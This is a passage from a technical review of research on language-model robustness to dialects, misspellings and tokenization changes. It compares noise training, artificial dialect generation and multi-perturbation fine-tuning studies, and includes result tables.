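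Some text is already split so finely that a variation can add few tokens. Llama-2's tokenizer splits standard Arabic almost into single letters, with 1.10 characters per token, and the figure is the same for the dialects. A typing error in Arabic can replace a token but can hardly add one. Extra tokens would therefore explain almost none of the loss from dialect, typing errors, or any interaction between them.

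Unusual token splits are also a weak explanation for large drops in performance in English. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their performance on 20 benchmarks when the text was split into tokens at random, and up to 90.8% when it was split into single characters. The models processed the unusual splits as if the text contained misspellings, which supports the idea that they handle different variations in a shared way. But a real misspelling changes the letters as well as the splits, and a dialect may change the grammar and vocabulary too.

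### Missing clues

In "Tom was paid by Ann", both "was" and "by" indicate that Tom received the money. Suppose dialect grammar removes one such clue from 30% of questions and misspelling removes the other from 20%. If the two are independent, 6% of questions lose both. The interaction then depends on how the model uses the clues:

| Assumption | Loss from dialect | Loss from misspelling | Loss from both | δ |
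|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either clue is enough | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| The model needs both clues | 30 | 20 | 44 | +6 |
| Both variations remove the same clue, and misspelling affects only questions that dialect also affects | 30 | 20 | 30 | +20 |

If the model can use either clue in place of the other, the combined effect of the variations is superadditive, meaning larger than the sum of their separate effects. If the model needs both clues, the combined effect is subadditive, or smaller than that sum, but it matches the multiplicative rule exactly.

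The sign of δ alone can't identify the mechanism. DeepSeek's IFEval score barely fell with learners' English until typing errors were added. That could happen because the model needs only one of two clues and loses both only when the variations are combined, or because the loss accelerates as tokens break up. A positive δ doesn't identify the mechanism either, because saturation can produce one in any case.

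### Training on noisy text helps with dialect

If misspelling and dialect share a route, training on one might protect against the other. In their 2026 study, Srivastava and Chiang tested this with continued pre-training, which resumes a model's original training on new text. They trained Llama-2-7B on web text in standard German, Italian and Arabic under five conditions:

- clean text
- letter noise, with at most one random letter error per word
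- new splits, which break words into different tokens but leave the spelling alone
- random tokens in place of up to 5% of the originals
- sound changes of the kind that separate dialects from the standard

In the four noisy conditions, about half the documents stayed clean. The researchers adjusted the new splits and sound changes to break up the text about as much as letter noise does. They then froze the model and trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of standard text, and tested these classifiers on dialects. The tasks included recognizing what a user wants (intent), labelling the details of a request (slots) and finding named entities. These are the average scores on dialect:

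| Language and task | No extra training | Clean text | New splits | Letter noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, intent | 61.1 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 71.2 |
| German, slots | 14.7 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 18.7 |
| German, named entities | 42.7 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 45.7 |
| Italian, intent | 70.4 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| Italian, slots | 18.1 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Italian, named entities | 51.6 | 54.5 | 53.8 | 55.6 |
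| Arabic, topic | 73.9 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| Arabic, sentiment | 54.5 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Arabic, named entities | 50.3 | 54.0 | 52.9 | 52.7 |
| **Average** | **48.6** | **51.4** | **50.8** | **52.9** |

Training on letter noise gave the best result in six of the nine settings. In one of them, the original model classified a South Tyrolean request to set an alarm ("stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah") as a restaurant booking, while the model trained on letter noise classified it correctly.

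Letter noise accounts for only part of the average gain of 4.3 points, since clean text alone provided 2.8. The noise added a further 3.8 points in German, 0.7 in Italian and none in Arabic. This fits the tokenization figures, in which Arabic dialects are no more fragmented than standard Arabic. It also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the German dialects in these tests differ from the standard mainly in spelling.

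Training on the new splits is the best test of whether broken tokens are the problem. It gave the model as much practice with fragmented words as letter noise did, but the model scored 0.6 points lower on average than when trained on clean text. Training on random tokens or sound changes did no better than clean text either. Letter noise therefore seems to help because it changes letters, not because it breaks up tokens. It helped more where it had made the model's representations of matching standard and dialect sentences more alike (a correlation of 0.81), but the correlation doesn't prove that this similarity caused the gains.

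Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on varied splits made models less sensitive to them, and that fine-tuning in English alone also helped in other languages. Protection can therefore transfer between languages even if it does not extend to a different kind of variation.

Training with noise did little harm to performance on standard text. Scores on the standard varieties rose by 0.8 points on average across the five kinds of training. The slot labelling score in standard German fell from 30.8 to 28.6 after training with letter noise, but it also fell to 28.7 after training on clean text, so the noise did not cause the drop. Letter noise also did best in a smaller check on Qwen2-7B, except in finding named entities in German and Arabic, where the original model did best.

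Training on letter noise is less likely to help with unfamiliar dialect vocabulary. In their 2024 study, Srivastava and Chiang trained BERT on nine artificial changes to English, using between 264 and 26,415 sentences. A few examples helped the model handle changed letters, but more data soon stopped helping. The model needed far more data to handle new words or meanings, but then improved greatly. A model may therefore need two kinds of training to handle a sentence that contains both a dialect word and a typing error.

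### Training on artificial dialects

Real dialects differ from the standard language in sounds, word endings and vocabulary all at once. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) imitate this by generating artificial dialects from a standard language. Their program replaces sounds with similar ones, swaps suffixes, and alters function words (small grammatical words such as "with") and, occasionally, other words. It applies each replacement consistently within an artificial dialect. For example, the Italian "Paul accetta con riluttanza" ("Paul accepts reluctantly") becomes "Paul acceddu gen riluttanza".

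The team fine-tuned two models to translate such text into English, then tested them on 49 real languages and dialects from six groups. These are the average results for varieties that scored below 25 before training, on the BLEU scale of 0 to 100:

| Training | M2M-100 | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| Standard language, unaltered | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Standard language with random changes | +0.4 | +0.1 |
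| Artificial dialects | +4.1 | +3.2 |

The average gain was largest for M2M-100 on Romance varieties, at 11.5 points, and was only 1.0 point on Arabic dialects. Varieties that a model already translated well gained little or got worse.

Training on random changes was almost useless here, although random letter noise was the best training in the study of German, Italian and Arabic. The two results are compatible because Bafna and colleagues also replaced whole words at random, and because translation requires the model to recover each word, while a classifier may need only the topic. They used the same sound changes that did no better than clean text in the other study, so the changes to suffixes and function words, or the combination of all the changes, may explain the difference.

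They also tried removing variation from the input. Replacing dialect function words with standard ones before translation raised M2M-100's average by 4.3 points, while replacing only the other words raised it by 0.5. Combining function-word replacement with training on artificial dialects raised it by 6.1 points. Replacing words requires a word list for each dialect, and it often made the translation worse for varieties the model already handled well, such as French and Spanish.

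### Training on several perturbations in separate inputs

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, asked whether training a model on one perturbation helps or harms it on others. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a table, contradicts it or does neither. The perturbations were letter errors, paraphrases, negation, and changes to numbers and places. Negation and changes to numbers or places often change the correct answer, as negation did in FLUKE.

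They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 500 examples of one type at a time, and then on 500 of each type mixed together. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Extra training | Clean | Letter errors | Paraphrases | Negation | Numbers | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 57.3 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 |
| Letter errors | 75.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| Paraphrases | 73.6 | 58.3 | 66.8 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
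| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | 62.4 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Numbers | 62.1 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 |
| Places | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| All five, mixed | 72.6 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 |

Training on either numbers or places helped with the other, but lowered accuracy on letter errors by about 10 points and on clean statements by more. Training on letter errors helped slightly with paraphrases but hurt performance on the other three variations.

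Mixed training raised average accuracy over the five types by 8.5 points. It barely lowered accuracy on these clean statements, but lowered it by 3.1 points on a clean test set from unfamiliar domains. The whole gain came from negation, numbers and places. Accuracy fell slightly on letter errors and paraphrases, the two types that don't change the meaning.

The team also tried two other strategies. Training on one type after another worked worse because the model forgot earlier types. The best of four orders raised the average by 4.4 points, and two orders lowered it. Using more examples of the types that were hardest for the model gained slightly more than an equal mix when there were 1,000 examples in total (7.2 against 6.7 points) or 1,500 (7.9 against 7.0), but slightly less with 500 (5.3 against 5.8).

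An older result may help explain why training on some perturbations helps more than training on others. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) measured how easily four models learned to detect each of eight perturbations. Perturbations that were easier to detect lowered accuracy more, and the models gained more from training on them. The researchers tested the perturbations only one at a time.

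For larger models, Gupta and colleagues put explanations and worked examples in the prompt instead. GPT-3.5 averaged 57.6% on the five altered sets with a plain prompt. Explaining letter errors in the prompt, with examples, raised the average to 67.1%, with gains on all five sets. But worked examples without any perturbations alone raised the average to 64.2%, so the warning about letter errors contributed at most 3 points. When one prompt covered all five types, more examples helped more than longer explanations.

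Each test statement contained only one type of change, so none of these results concern combined variation. A model can handle letter errors in one statement and a paraphrase in another, yet fail when a single statement contains both. The team left applying several perturbations to the same input for later work.

### Does "mixed" noise mean several edits in one prompt?

The same question arises about *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), in which Liu, Foundjem and colleagues fine-tuned small code-writing models on instructions with altered letters, words or sentences. They say their mixed test approximates real conditions in which several perturbations occur together. But each training instruction received only one of nine kinds of edit, so the mixed training set apparently pools instructions with different single edits.

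The paper doesn't describe how the mixed test set was built, but the scores suggest that it is also a pool of prompts, each with one kind of edit. StarCoderBase-1B, fine-tuned on clean instructions, solved 14.3% of the problems with letter edits, 18.4% with word edits, 18.9% with sentence edits and 17.9% in the mixed test. If each mixed prompt contained all three kinds of edit, the mixed score would probably be below 14.3%. For five of the six versions of this model, the mixed score lies between the lowest and highest separate scores.

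Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. These are the average shares of problems solved at the first attempt:

| Fine-tuning | Clean prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Clean instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Altered instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Training on altered instructions instead of clean ones raised scores on altered prompts by half a point but lowered scores on clean prompts by a full point. The paper emphasizes relative degradation, the share of its clean score that a model loses on altered prompts, which fell from 12.8% to 8.2%. This measure can improve just because the clean score falls. For example, StarCoderBase-1B's relative degradation fell from 16.0% to 12.4%, even though the share of altered problems it solved also fell slightly, from 17.9% to 17.7%.

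Protection against one kind of edit also transferred poorly to the others for this model. Compared with training on clean instructions, training on letter edits raised its score by 1.3 points on letter edits but lowered it by 3.2 on word edits and 2.3 on sentence edits. Training on the pool improved all three, by 2.3, 0.1 and 0.3 points. The test has only 161 problems, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

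### Combinations absent from training

Testing whether separate training protects against a combination requires keeping that combination out of the training data. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, the study of six image corruptions mentioned earlier, is one example of such a test on images. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) report a training method that protects image classifiers against any combination of the changes they tested, which include hue, brightness and rotation. Neither result is much evidence about sentences, where one edit can remove the word that would have made another edit understandable.

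No language study appears to have used this design for dialect, code-switching and misspelling. DialUp comes closest, because its models were trained on artificial dialects and then had to translate real ones with mixtures of changes that the artificial ones did not contain. But the artificial dialects combined changes to sounds, endings and words, so the results don't show whether training on each kind of change separately would have been enough.
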